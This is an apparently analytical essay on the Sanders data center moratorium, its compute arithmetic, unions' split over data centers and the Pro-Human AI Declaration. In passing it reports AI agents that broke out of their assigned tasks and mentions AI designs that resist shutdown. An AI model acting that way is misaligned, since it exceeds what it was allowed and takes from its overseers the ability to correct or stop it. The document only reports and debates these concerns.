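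Public positions on the moratorium from PauseAI or the Future of Life Institute are hard to find, though their staff may have given some in interviews or at local meetings. Both groups concentrate on how companies develop AI. On 18 November 2026, two weeks after the local votes against data centers, the institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a statement about AI that can build better AI rather than about the moratorium. The argument over the moratorium has therefore been mostly in essays and online discussions.

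### What existing sites can already do

Some arithmetic shows how much computing power companies would keep under the Sanders bill, which leaves existing data centers running.

The bill's test for sites equipped for AI starts at 20 megawatts. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, draws 0.7 kilowatts, or about 1.4 with its share of the server, network and cooling, so a 20-megawatt site can run about 14,000 of them. Nvidia rates the H100 at just under 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. Developers get perhaps 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14, because chips often sit idle while data moves between them. At that rate, the site would need about 200 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws.

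Newer chips do more operations with the same electricity. Nvidia sells its Blackwell chips in racks of 72 that draw about 120 kilowatts, and rates each chip at 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second. At 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a 20-megawatt site would hold 10,000 chips. Running at the same 40 percent of their rated speed, they would reach the threshold in about 116 days.

The largest data center in operation is Elon Musk's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that its computers could draw 946 megawatts.

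| Site | H100 chips | Days to 10^26 operations | Blackwell chips | Days to 10^26 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 megawatts | 14,000 | 200 | 10,000 | 116 |
| 45 megawatts, too small for New York's pause | 32,000 | 90 | 22,500 | 51 |
| 946 megawatts, already running | 676,000 | 4 | 473,000 | 2.5 |

These times assume that a developer uses the whole site for one training run, which few would do for long. Epoch AI's figure also leaves out cooling, so the times for Colossus 2 are slightly too long.

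With Blackwell chips, Colossus 2 could train about 150 models at the threshold in a year, while a new 20-megawatt site could train three. Banning new sites alone would therefore do almost nothing to limit models of the size state laws now cover, because the leading companies can already train them at existing sites.

A moratorium would do more to limit much larger models. A run of 10^28 operations, a hundred times the 10^26 threshold, would occupy all of Colossus 2 for about eight months. In Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026), Kirsten Stade writes that Nvidia has announced plans for a data center 100 times as large as the biggest of 2010, which could draw 0.1 gigawatts. A site that size would draw about 10 gigawatts and, if filled with Blackwell chips, could finish the same run in about 23 days. Preventing such sites is the strongest technical reason for someone worried about superintelligence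 to support a moratorium.

A moratorium's effect also depends on whether companies may replace their chips. Replacing H100s with Blackwells in the same 20 megawatts raises a site's output by about 75 percent without a new building. The Sanders bill would forbid such upgrades, but a measure that only withholds permits for new sites probably would not.

### How much time a freeze would buy

Opponents on the catastrophic risk side estimate that a full year without construction would delay the most advanced models by only months. That seems about right given Epoch AI's growth rates. Training compute grows 4.5-fold each year and better methods add a threefold gain, which together equal a 13.5-fold yearly increase in compute.

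If a freeze held compute constant, only the threefold gain from better methods would remain. Developers normally make that much progress in about five months (log 3 / log 13.5 = 0.42 years), so a year's freeze would set them back about seven months. The delay could be shorter, because existing sites have room for larger runs and companies could move chips from serving customers to training. It could be longer, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods.

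The delay grows with the length of the freeze, so a four-year freeze would delay developers by about 28 months. The objection that a freeze would delay them by just a few months holds only if the freeze is short. Opponents of the freeze expect that, if the bill passed at all, AI companies, their investors and officials worried about China would soon persuade Congress to repeal it.

They also ask how the time would be used, since a freeze doesn't fund safety research, start negotiations with Beijing, or help people who lose their jobs. Many of these critics would rather work for an international treaty against superintelligence, with inspectors monitoring large data centers much as they monitor nuclear material. Some concede that even a short delay might leave the important decisions to the president elected in 2028, whom they expect to handle AI better than the present administration.

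Another worry is what AI researchers call an overhang. Methods would keep improving while construction stopped, and if companies then installed several years' worth of chips at once, abilities could jump faster than anyone could test them. After a two-year freeze, returning to the old trend would mean about 20 times as much compute arriving within a short period. That seems unlikely, because chipmakers would have little reason to keep producing chips that American customers couldn't install, and very large sites take a year or more to build. Companies could shorten the wait, though, by building power plants during the freeze for the sites they plan to open afterwards.

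### Would the work move abroad?

When local opposition drives a noisy data center elsewhere, the town is at least rid of the noise. The move doesn't help catastrophic risk advocates, because a model that escapes human control is as dangerous in Malaysia as in Michigan, and it makes matters worse if the new site is beyond the reach of American law. Opponents of natural gas have a similar difficulty, since blocking a pipeline may reduce emissions or may only send customers to a dirtier fuel.

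Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at the nonprofit Public Knowledge, made this argument in a personal essay for Asterisk, *Pausing isn't policy*. She calls the bill "an attempted double-bank shot at AI safety" because it regulates buildings to limit compute, and limits compute to pause advances in AI's abilities. She argues that nuclear weapons depend on rare materials, but data centers mostly need land, electricity, cooling and fiber, which many countries have.

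Purser's main example is Singapore, which paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022 because of their energy and land use. Construction continued in the region, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have together committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. She also cites a projection that Middle Eastern data center capacity will grow from 1 gigawatt to 3.3 gigawatts in five years. The increase equals more than two sites the size of Colossus 2.

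Singapore is a weaker precedent than it looks because its neighbours could still buy American chips, whereas the Sanders bill's export ban would stop most such sales. A reader who had just revised a book to take account of the bill replied to Purser on Asterisk, arguing that the export ban made it the closest thing to a pause that anyone in office was offering. Purser agreed and added that the bill, if it could pass, would slow AI at least marginally.

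They still disagreed about whether the export clause was a good use of American power over the chip supply. Purser expects that power to shrink as China develops its own chips, and she would reserve it for agreements on AI safety. The bill also sets labour and environmental conditions. If Japan began to test every advanced model before release but kept its present labour laws, it would have done what catastrophic risk advocates most want, yet American companies might still be unable to sell it chips. The reader replied that the clause lists AI safety and existential risks before workers and the environment, but a country would have to meet all the conditions regardless of their order.

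Purser wants Congress to strengthen the government's AI testing body, require evaluations of the most advanced models, pass whistleblower protections, and control chip exports separately. Unlike a freeze, mandatory tests would apply to models trained at existing sites. She also argues that combining so many problems in one bill makes Congress less likely to solve any of them. But Congress hasn't passed mandatory testing as a separate law either.

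### The political cost of joining

Some catastrophic risk advocates worry more about the campaign's reputation than about whether it fails. They credit Sanders with talking seriously about loss of control when he announced the bill, but they expect the public to see it as an environmental measure, and they think some of the environmental claims are wrong. They worry that if the first well-known bill to mention extinction is also about water, opponents can dismiss later proposals as disguised left-wing environmentalism.

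Estimates of water use show why some catastrophic risk advocates are nervous about joining the campaign. Food & Water Watch's *Congress*, a form letter that supporters can send to their representatives, says that AI in the United States could consume more water than 18.5 million households. At 2.5 people per household, that is about 46 million people. Ruddock (2025), in *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium*, cites a forecast that all American data centers could use as much water as 10 million people by the end of the decade. The figures may differ in what they count, such as whether they include the water that power plants use. Still, an advocate who repeated the larger figure to a sceptical legislator could end up arguing about water instead of AI.

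The complaint about electricity is stronger. Jenna Ruddock, advocacy director of the media policy group Free Press, quotes Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, who says data centers in her part of Virginia have contracted for 47 gigawatts from a utility whose demand peaks at 23. Developers may never use all of it, but the utility has to plan for what it has promised. Catastrophic risk advocates can support a freeze without endorsing every claim others make for it, though they can't control which claims reporters associate with them.

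Purser thinks the bill could lead people to see AI safety as a left-wing cause when it needs support from both parties. She says it might also push Republicans to think harder about governing AI, and that it is hard to predict which will happen.

People in both parties oppose data centers, as the Texas audits and the polls show. The fear of partisanship therefore applies more to the federal bill, whose sponsors are two of the best-known politicians on the left, and to some of the organisations behind it. Food & Water Watch advertises "a strategy to fight Trump & Musk through 2028" on its website and, after the midterms, asked for donations under the slogan "The Blue Wave opened Congress' doors". Catastrophic risk advocates who ally with the group could lose access to Republicans, and perhaps to Musk, an early donor to the Future of Life Institute.

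Purser and her critic disagree about how much the bill concerns AI safety. Purser pointed to a statement that Sen. Bernie Sanders's office issued on 23 February, after Denver's mayor had announced a moratorium, which put land, water and electricity costs ahead of other concerns. Her critic answered that the office's announcement a month later opens with a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". Both are right about the documents. The bill's findings quote warnings about extinction, but as Purser says, most of its conditions concern jobs, utility bills and communities.

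### Why some advocates would join anyway

The first argument for joining is that residents have more say over data centers than over how companies train models. They can often vote on whether a company may build in their town, and officials have to listen to them at zoning hearings. Taylor Frazier McCollum of Landover, Maryland, started a petition in June 2025 against a data center planned a mile from home. According to Ruddock, it gathered more than 20,000 signatures, and by September Prince George's County had imposed a six-month moratorium. By mid-December, towns or counties in at least fourteen states had done the same.

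In June 2026 many catastrophic risk advocates were working to elect Alex Bores to Congress. Some of them pointed out that even if Bores won, one new member of the minority party could do little in a Congress that passes few laws. They suggested putting some of that effort into fights over data centers, which already angered the public. Bores then lost the primary, which removed the main alternative to joining those fights.

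Others replied that the anger has little to do with catastrophic risk. They argued that most complaints are local ones about water, noise, air and electricity prices, and that people who dislike AI in general only partly overlap with those who fight a particular data center. Those who wanted to join answered that many opponents care most about lost jobs and the power of technology companies, and target data centers because they can win there. The polls described earlier mostly support the sceptics, since respondents mention the environment and cost more often than jobs, but they also show some of this wider distrust. That distrust gives catastrophic risk advocates an opening, though they would still have to persuade people.

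One catastrophic risk advocate proposed adding the movement's own demands to local measures. For example, a county commissioner drafting a data center ban might include a clause forbidding AI companies to supply untested models in the county. The advocate expected a legal challenge but didn't mind, because the aim was to make people ask what an untested model is. A ballot measure would raise that question with every voter, even if it failed.

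The tactic has legal problems that its supporters haven't addressed. SB 53 and SB 315, which catastrophic risk groups backed, limit local regulation and would probably void the clause in California and Illinois. Some states also restrict a ballot measure to a single subject, which would give a developer grounds to challenge the whole ban. Residents who were about to win easily, as in Monterey Park, where the measure got 86 percent of the vote, might reasonably refuse to take that risk for someone else's cause.

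Changes to the federal bill look more promising. Adding the number and type of AI chips to its quarterly reports on data centers would show which companies can train the most powerful models, and the other supporters would give up nothing. The reports would also cover existing data centers, which a construction freeze leaves running. In *Writers Keep Trashing Sanders's Data Center Bill*, a defender of the bill suggests that Congress might pass the reporting rules even if it rejected the freeze. If the reports included chip counts, catastrophic risk advocates would have good reason to accept that compromise.

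The bill's text requires Congress to meet every condition before the freeze ends, but the same defender claims that a law on just one of the bill's eight subjects, such as subsidies, would be enough. Under that reading, the freeze would be far less useful to people worried about extinction, because a law with nothing on AI safety would end it. Supporters who read the bill so differently would probably split as soon as Congress offered them part of what they wanted.

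Another argument for joining the campaign holds even if the bill fails. A second reader on Asterisk compared the campaign with the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement for more housing, which includes developers, libertarians and socialists, some of whom detest each other. The reader argued that people worried about electricity bills are more likely to listen to warnings about dangerous AI from a campaign that takes that concern seriously. Even some of the bill's critics on the catastrophic risk side thought the best outcome was for it to make the idea of a pause respectable and then fail.

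### Environmental groups begin to warn about advanced AI

Some environmental campaigners have since moved towards catastrophic risk arguments, as Food & Water Watch's statements over 2026 show. In a March report calling for a moratorium, Food & Water Watch (2026) named climate, water, lost jobs, social instability and corporate consolidation as the dangers. Its form letter for the moratorium bill cites energy bills, water, the climate and damage to communities.

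Food & Water Watch's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a letter that supporters could send to Congress around the time Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in September, opens instead by warning that top AI scientists put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 10 percent. It also quotes Altman on losing control of the future. Data centers appear in one sentence, which accuses the people giving these warnings of "ruining communities and our environment with dirty AI data centers". The letter connects the two issues by blaming the same companies for both, but it doesn't argue that fewer data centers would make AI safer.

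On 13 November, ten days after the election, two Food & Water Watch staff members called for restraint on AI development itself. *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* (Schlosberg and Jones, 2026) singles out American companies such as Anthropic as a threat to "our economy, democracy, and our planet". Its summary doesn't mention extinction, and Food & Water Watch filed the essay under data centers. Someone looking for news about a local project would therefore find an argument about advanced AI. The reader on Asterisk had hoped the Sanders bill would work in much the same way.

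Other environmental writers put extinction first. In July, *Growth mania is fueling dangerous advances in AI* (Otchere, 2026) described AI risk as the "apex of growth mania", with a few technology leaders gambling with everyone's future in pursuit of economic growth. This gives environmentalists a reason of their own to worry about extinction, since many already blame the pursuit of growth for climate change.

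The Limits to AI Act, a proposal from the Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy, takes a similar approach. The center argues that economies cannot keep growing on a finite planet. Stade presents the proposal in an essay that Resilience republished on 12 November. She begins with AI agents that broke out of their assigned tasks and the possibility that AI will develop beyond human control, then turns to energy and water use, air pollution and noise, harms she calls "already very real". Sanders's February statement covers the two sets of dangers in the reverse order. Stade treats both as reasons for legal limits on AI.

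It is unclear whether catastrophic risk advocates did much to cause this change. Stade cites the summer's incidents and the AI executives who then asked for regulation, and Food & Water Watch's letter quotes people at Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither Stade nor the letter mentions PauseAI or the Future of Life Institute. Environmental groups may have changed their minds because of what the companies disclosed. If so, catastrophic risk advocates gained allies without having to join the moratorium campaign.

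## Unions on both sides of the data center fight

Construction unions helped defeat data center bills in several states in 2026, while unions of nurses and professors endorsed the Sanders moratorium. The split depends more on how a union's members encounter AI than on the divide between blue-collar and white-collar workers described in Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026). Electricians and pipefitters earn wages by building the sites, while nurses, teachers, actors and drivers work for employers who may use AI to monitor, direct or replace them. The Teamsters don't fit Jacobin's description because their truck drivers are as exposed to automation as any office worker.

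### Construction jobs and AI layoffs

Data centers account for 2.3 percent of all American construction spending, or about $50 billion a year at the pace of April 2026, according to Census Bureau figures cited in Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). But Plautz (2026), in *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*, cites the Bureau of Labor Statistics for a share of nearly 30 percent. That figure probably refers to a narrower class of buildings, since 30 percent of all construction spending would be about $650 billion a year.

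Some union branches depend on this work much more than the national figure suggests. Levy (2026), in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*, reports officials' estimates that data centers account for at least 40 percent of the hours worked by building trades members around Columbus, Ohio, and at least half of those worked by members of the Washington, D.C., branch of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW). In western Pennsylvania, a boilermakers' branch that had recruited no apprentices for four years was assembling a class of more than 200, because data centers need power plants.

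Electricians have the most to gain. According to IBEW's *'Essential to the Future of AI'* (2026), electrical subcontractors receive 45 to 70 percent of the construction cost of a typical data center. On a project that costs $550 million to build, that would be $248 million to $385 million, though much of it would pay for equipment.

The number of jobs is harder to establish. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Data Center Core Messages Responses* (2026), a set of talking points for supporters of data centers, says that the industry directly employs more than 600,000 people and "supports" 4.7 million jobs. The second number presumably includes jobs at suppliers and at businesses where the workers spend their pay. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction jobs tied to data centers are 319,000 above their earlier trend, Fortune reported in December 2026. A contractors' association told Levy that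 data center construction is probably about one-third union, like other commercial construction, whereas only 11 percent of all construction workers belong to a union. At those rates, union members would hold between about 35,000 and 106,000 of the 319,000 jobs.

Most data center jobs end when construction is finished. *How 1,800 workers are powering Pennsylvania's data innovation campus* (Zito, 2026) cites a company announcement that more than 1,800 tradespeople and contractors were working at Homer City, a combined energy and data center site in Pennsylvania. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* notes that electricians and other well-paid workers often travel from project to project, so a town may get fewer local jobs than it expects. It also cites an Indiana utility's finding that data centers create 100 times fewer jobs per unit of power than other industries.

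The same Fortune article reports that Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while U.S. employers lay off or discharge well over a million people in an ordinary month. The count relies on companies' own explanations, and some may blame AI for cuts they wanted anyway. In AFSCME's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), a resolution submitted to the public employees' union's August convention, delegates accused officials of using AI as an excuse for cuts that budget shortfalls had caused. Other companies may replace people without mentioning AI, or stop hiring.

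The 319,000 construction jobs and the 208,000 layoffs can't be subtracted to get a net effect on jobs. The first is an estimate of extra jobs at one time, while the second counts layoffs over three and a half years, and many of those people will have found other work. Neither figure measures harm to workers who keep their jobs. Jamie Brown, of National Nurses United, says hospital executives use AI to push unsafe staffing levels and override nurses' judgment, which could happen without any layoffs.

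### Against the "oligarchs", but not for a moratorium

In April 2026, leaders of several large unions joined Sanders to denounce "AI oligarchs". Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* reports that Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, called the race to advance AI without protections "reckless and dangerous". Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers said that a few billionaires wanted all the profits. Sanders used the event to press for his moratorium, but according to Bloomberg Law, only two of the union leaders there, from the nurses and the flight attendants, explicitly supported a slowdown.

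Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, later said she had stood with Sanders but "did not call for the moratorium". She was deferring to the AFL-CIO, although an affiliate of her own union, the professors' association, had endorsed the bill. In 2025 her union accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for an AI training center, which some teachers criticised, according to Truthout (2026). Truthout also lists the flight attendants' union among the bill's backers, but Bloomberg Law found in June that the union had not formally endorsed it.

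At their June convention, AFL-CIO delegates resolved that union labour should build data centers and that technology companies should pay their share of energy and water costs. They also asked for rules on AI at work, including disclosure when employers use it in hiring. Afterwards, when Semafor suggested to Shuler that she would not support a moratorium, she answered "No." She argued that unions could have responsible construction and good jobs, and warned that companies might move the work overseas.

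Shuler says the choice between workers and communities is a false one. The AAUP, the professors' association, also rejects a "false choice" between union jobs and democratic oversight, but concludes that Congress should stop construction until that oversight exists. Sara Nelson of the flight attendants' union thought the AFL-CIO resolution fell short, and wanted all the unions to meet and compare how AI affects their industries.

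The public employees' union AFSCME was closer to a compromise. In *Data Centers* (2026), another resolution for the union's August convention, delegates proposed that its branches consider supporting state and local moratoriums where officials need time to study the effects. They opposed subsidies and nondisclosure agreements, and asked for union-style standards, including prevailing wages (the usual local rate for a trade), apprenticeships and local hiring.

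### How the building trades answer campaigners

Union officials often defend data centers more bluntly than the companies do. At council meetings, they are sometimes the only people in the audience who speak in favor of a project. Rob Bair, who leads Pennsylvania's building trades council, told Levy that towns should ask for better plans or money for schools instead of rejecting projects outright.

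Unions also respond to opponents who discount the jobs because they are temporary. Jason Shedlock, Bair's counterpart in Maine, told Plautz that "the construction industry is about a string of temporary jobs". Even a short moratorium alarms these unions because an electrician needs another project when the present one ends. Todd Vachon, who studies labour at Rutgers University, says that if there is no construction, members depend on unemployment benefits until those run out.

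Sanders's chief political adviser, Faiz Shakir, accepts that the construction jobs may be good, but he told Politico that a brief supply of them would not help workers much if many more people lost their long-term jobs as a result. For an individual union leader, the two losses are unequal, because a moratorium would certainly take construction work from the leader's own members, whereas any jobs that AI destroys may belong to another union's members and may disappear whether or not a given data center is built.

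Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, made a version of that argument to Levy, saying that if his union decided to have a moratorium, "the data centers would still be getting built". That is a reasonable answer to someone who wants pipefitters to refuse the work, but not to Sanders, whose bill would stop nonunion contractors too. McManus may also understate his union's power. Its own survey found that its members work on more than 90 percent of American data center projects, so a refusal could cause long delays while companies looked for replacements.

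Some members also have doubts. An article titled *Some Electricians Think Building Data Centers Is for Sellouts* describes companies competing for skilled workers on enormous projects with tight deadlines. Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026) features Andres Gutierrez, a union steward who worked 58-hour weeks on an Amazon data center near Silicon Valley and couldn't wait to leave. Neither article shows how common such views are.

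### The American Infrastructure Alliance

On 28 September 2026, AI companies, investors and unions announced a joint campaign against moratoriums. The American Infrastructure Alliance (2026) calls itself the first nationwide coalition of labour and business on the subject. Its members, as listed by Nichols (2026), in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*, are:

| Companies and investors | Unions |
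| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers |
| Blackstone, an investment firm | Plumbers and Pipefitters |
| QTS, a data center operator that Blackstone owns | Sheet Metal, Air, Rail and Transportation Workers (SMART) |
| SoftBank, a Japanese investment group | Iron Workers |
| | Heat and Frost Insulators |

Nichols describes the budget only as "multimillion-dollar". The group planned to start in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina. It offers to help state and local officials write data center standards in 2027, and hopes in return to prevent construction bans. The unions are meant to persuade officials through their members, who live in the places concerned. The group's Texas advertisement appeals to Governor Abbott, who had ordered the state's audits eight weeks earlier.

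Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) describes a campaign separate from the alliance. It is run by Build American AI, a nonprofit with about $50 million in cash and ties to Leading the Future, the fund that attacked Alex Bores.

OpenAI and the building trades had already worked together for months. In March they announced a partnership on union jobs and apprenticeships (Axios' *OpenAI bets on union labor to scale AI infrastructure* (2026)). Microsoft and Meta made similar agreements. The companies need both workers and approval from towns that distrust them. Mike Monroe, chief of staff of the building trades' national federation, told Bloomberg Law that "it's helpful to have us in the room".

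In the alliance's own poll, 67 percent of Ohioans had an unfavourable opinion of data centers and 18 percent a favourable one. The result reversed for data centers that pledged low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue, but people may doubt such promises when a real company makes them. Five weeks after the launch, opponents of the industry won all 21 of Ohio's local votes. The alliance, though, was preparing for the 2027 legislative sessions and had not set out to influence the midterms.

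SMART represents railroad workers as well as the sheet metal workers who build data centers, and it opposes employers' use of AI for surveillance. It also objects to corporate tax giveaways for data centers, though other building trades unions have defended them in Virginia and Illinois.

### What unions could ask for

In Jacobin, Ginny Hogan argues that construction unions could make much larger demands of AI companies, which need support because opposition to data centers has grown quickly. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg center found that 49 percent of Americans opposed local data centers in March and 61 percent in July, and an August Heatmap poll found 75 percent opposed. Hogan thinks the building trades can use this need to bargain over safety, job protection and the distribution of profits, and so ally with opponents of data centers.

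In the simplest existing bargain, a developer agrees to hire union workers on set terms and the unions support the project. National unions have negotiated labour agreements for the Oracle and OpenAI campus in Saline Township, Michigan, and for the "Project Blue" data center in Arizona. The IBEW also wants to make data center owners pay their fair share of grid costs, as do many local opponents.

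Job protection for other workers is much harder to win this way. OpenAI could promise its electricians two more years of work, but it does not employ the nurses whose jobs its software might change. To protect them, it would have to write limits into its contracts with hospitals, which could then buy from a competitor. A construction union also has the most influence before the site opens, but the software may replace people years later. A law would last longer than such a bargain and cover every supplier.

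Sharing profits would probably need a law too. Under one proposal, AI companies would give the federal government shares and the public would receive the returns. Shuler was sceptical when Semafor asked her about it, partly because she doubts that Trump would let workers benefit. The AFL-CIO would rather influence how companies earn their profits.

In *It's Time for Labor to Join the Fight Against Data Centers*, published by In These Times, Stephen Lerner argues that unions should change sides altogether. Another strategy, published by The Real News Network, is to organise workers at choke points in the data center supply chain. Workers who make transformers, for example, could delay many sites at once by striking, then settle on particular terms. The IBEW also has members who make transformers, but its leaders want data center construction to continue.

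### Would environmental groups accept the bargain?

Events in state legislatures suggest how far the building trades will go to satisfy environmental groups. The table draws on Levy and Plautz.

| State | Proposal in 2026 | Unions' response | Result by early June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Jersey | Tax breaks only for data centers that meet wage or labour standards | The carpenters lobbied for it | The bill moved quickly |
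| Pennsylvania | Governor Shapiro's standards, with prevailing wages and at least 200 construction jobs per project | Union leaders helped write them | Awaiting action by legislators |
| Colorado | Clean energy requirements, later combined with tax breaks | Opposed, even after the tax breaks | The sponsor withdrew the bill |
| Illinois | Limits on electricity demand and costs, including a duty for sites to supply their own energy | Opposed | The bill failed to advance |
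| Maine | A study of restrictions, later combined with a temporary ban | Supported the study, then withdrew support | The governor vetoed the bill |

Unions supported rules that improved wages on a project and opposed those that might reduce the number of projects. The clearest example is Colorado, where Cathy Kipp added tax breaks to her bill to win labour's support. Climate Jobs Colorado, a coalition of unions that describes itself as pro-environment, still opposed the bill. Its director feared that developers would move to Wyoming and burn fossil fuels there.

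A bargain could satisfy some environmental demands. Earthjustice's *How We Rallied a Big Coalition to Stop a Shady Data Center* lists the organisation's aims as disclosure, making data centers pay the electricity costs, and clean energy. The AFL-CIO and the IBEW already support making data centers pay, and disclosure would eliminate few construction jobs. Clean energy would be harder to agree on because many union members also build and maintain gas plants. A group such as Food & Water Watch, which questions whether the industry can operate responsibly at all, would get little from better terms. The Saline Township project had a labour agreement, but many residents and local legislators still opposed it.

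### The compute is the same

Most versions of the bargain offer catastrophic risk advocates nothing. The Saline Township campus is planned at 1.4 gigawatts, enough for about 700,000 Blackwell chips at 2 kilowatts each. On the same assumptions as before, it could complete a training run of 10^28 operations in about 165 days, compared with eight months at Colossus 2. Having union members install the cables and the company pay for its electricity doesn't change those figures. Higher wages might slow construction slightly, but the partnerships also pay to train more electricians, which speeds construction up.

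Hogan's demand for safety could help, depending on what it meant. Construction unions usually use the word to mean preventing accidents on site. If they asked for outside testing of the models, they would face the same obstacle as with job guarantees, because the company that signs the building contract may not train the models. QTS, for instance, builds data centers for other companies.

Catastrophic risk advocates would do better to ask construction unions to support laws on how companies develop AI, which don't take work away from union members. The Iron Workers supported SB 1047 and, in 2025, SB 53, and the alliance's stated aims would not stop them from backing a stricter law on testing. But a cap on compute would reduce the demand for very large sites, so the unions in the alliance would have the same reason to fight it as they have to fight a moratorium.

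## The Pro-Human AI Declaration and objections to the alliance

Several unions signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration of 4 March 2026 with the Future of Life Institute, whose 2023 pause letter AI harms activists had attacked. This was almost seven months before other unions, in the building trades, joined OpenAI in the American Infrastructure Alliance. The declaration's signatories included teachers, actors, evangelical leaders, AI researchers and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. Some people on the left think no agreement about AI justifies appearing beside Bannon.

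### From AI labs to churches and unions

For years the institute mainly addressed people who build or study AI. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the principles from its 2017 conference, and the 2023 letter asked labs to stop training. In *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, explained why it changed its audience. Some of its former colleagues now ran companies that were racing each other, and Aguirre thought only the US government could have restrained them, but it was backing them instead.

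In October 2025 the institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supported building it. The preamble listed the loss of jobs, freedom and dignity among the dangers, along with human extinction. The first signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Wozniak, who had all signed earlier warnings. They also included Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the actor Stephen Fry.

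The statement made a single demand, which came from the catastrophic risk side. People from other movements could sign it but could not add their own concerns. The institute asked prospective allies to help write its next document.

### Two days in New Orleans

In early January 2026, about 90 people met at a Marriott in New Orleans. Max Tegmark, another of the institute's founders, had invited them after a smaller trial meeting in Manhattan. According to Nguyen, the guests did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room, where they found church leaders, conservative academics and union representatives. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. The guest list is still private, though a few participants have identified themselves.

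The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who runs its futures programme, told Nguyen that companies' views had eventually dominated other events because of their size and money. The companies' absence also removed one of the critics' best arguments from 2023, that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a warning about their own products.

It is less clear who wrote the text. Catherine Bracy, who leads the housing and labour campaign group TechEquity, attended and says the participants created the declaration together over two days. The institute's press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), describes several drafting workshops, with the New Orleans meeting ratifying the result. Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers helped draft the text but could not go to New Orleans.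 The participants therefore probably amended and approved an existing draft.

Participants voted on each position, and the least popular one in the declaration got 94 percent, or about 85 of the 90 people in the room. The figure is less impressive than it sounds because it covers only positions in the final text. If participants rejected a proposal on data centers, for example, it would not show up. The institute also chose the participants, and Tegmark had been talking to some of them for months.

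The speed of agreement surprised Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's *War Room* programme who now works for the campaign group Humans First. He told Nguyen that the room agreed on three points: AI alone should not control lethal weapons, companies should not profit from children's emotional attachment to chatbots, and AI should not become a legal person. The declaration narrowed the first point, barring only designs that let AI control weapons of mass destruction. An autonomous drone that picks its own human targets would be covered only by a general principle that people should be able to override AI systems.

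### What the signatories agreed to

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles under five headings and never mentions extinction. Its preamble describes a "race to replace" people, first as creators, carers and companions and then in most jobs. This wording fits the earlier finding that messages about jobs and children mobilise people more than messages about existential risk.

The headings do not quite match the two sides' concerns, so the table sorts the principles by the danger they address. Several principles could go in more than one row.

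| Subject | Number | Concrete enough to draft as a law | Too vague to enforce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control | 8 | Off-switches, outside review before development, a ban on designs that resist shutdown, no legal personhood for AI, a conditional ban on superintelligence | Humanity must "remain in control", no "lock-in" of society's future |
| Concentrated power | 7 | No government bailouts | Avoiding monopolies, sharing prosperity, no undue influence over rules |
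| Present harms | 12 | Testing chatbots for suicide risk, labelling AI content, letting people delete their data, professional duties for AI in health, law and finance | AI should not "enfeeble" users or supplant family and faith |
| Accountability for any harm | 6 | Developer liability, criminal penalties for executives, no using AI to escape responsibility | "Rigorous oversight" under unspecified safety standards |

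On a generous count, 18 of the declaration's 33 provisions could become law after some drafting. The chatbot rules are the easiest, and legislators in New York and Illinois had already started on similar ones. The off-switch requirement would raise the same difficulty with downloaded models as SB 1047's shutdown rule. A ban on superintelligence would need a definition of the term, and someone would have to decide when scientists had reached a consensus. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took on that task in their bill of September 2026.

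The declaration's principles on concentrated power are its weakest. They include no merger rule, no provision for public computing, and no measure to separate cloud companies from AI developers. The Project Liberty Institute signed the declaration but attached a note saying that the provisions on liability and competition needed more work. Conservatives who distrust regulation and unions that want more of it may not have had a remedy they both supported.

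None of the declaration's principles mention discrimination, workplace surveillance, copyright, electricity or water. The present harms it covers mostly affect children and people who confide in chatbots. It offers little to a tenant rejected by a screening program beyond general language on liability. Some catastrophic risk advocates had argued that religious conservatives would be easier allies than people who work on fairness and bias, partly because conservatives held power in Washington. The text is closer to what an alliance with those conservatives would write than to what Gebru and colleagues asked for in 2023.

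The declaration also does not address whether Congress may override state AI laws, or data centers, which had already divided the unions. The participants in New Orleans agreed on general principles and left the particulars for later, the opposite of what Sunstein recommended. About half of the declaration is open to Stix and Maas's criticism of agreements too vague to produce a policy.

### Who signed, and the AFL-CIO correction

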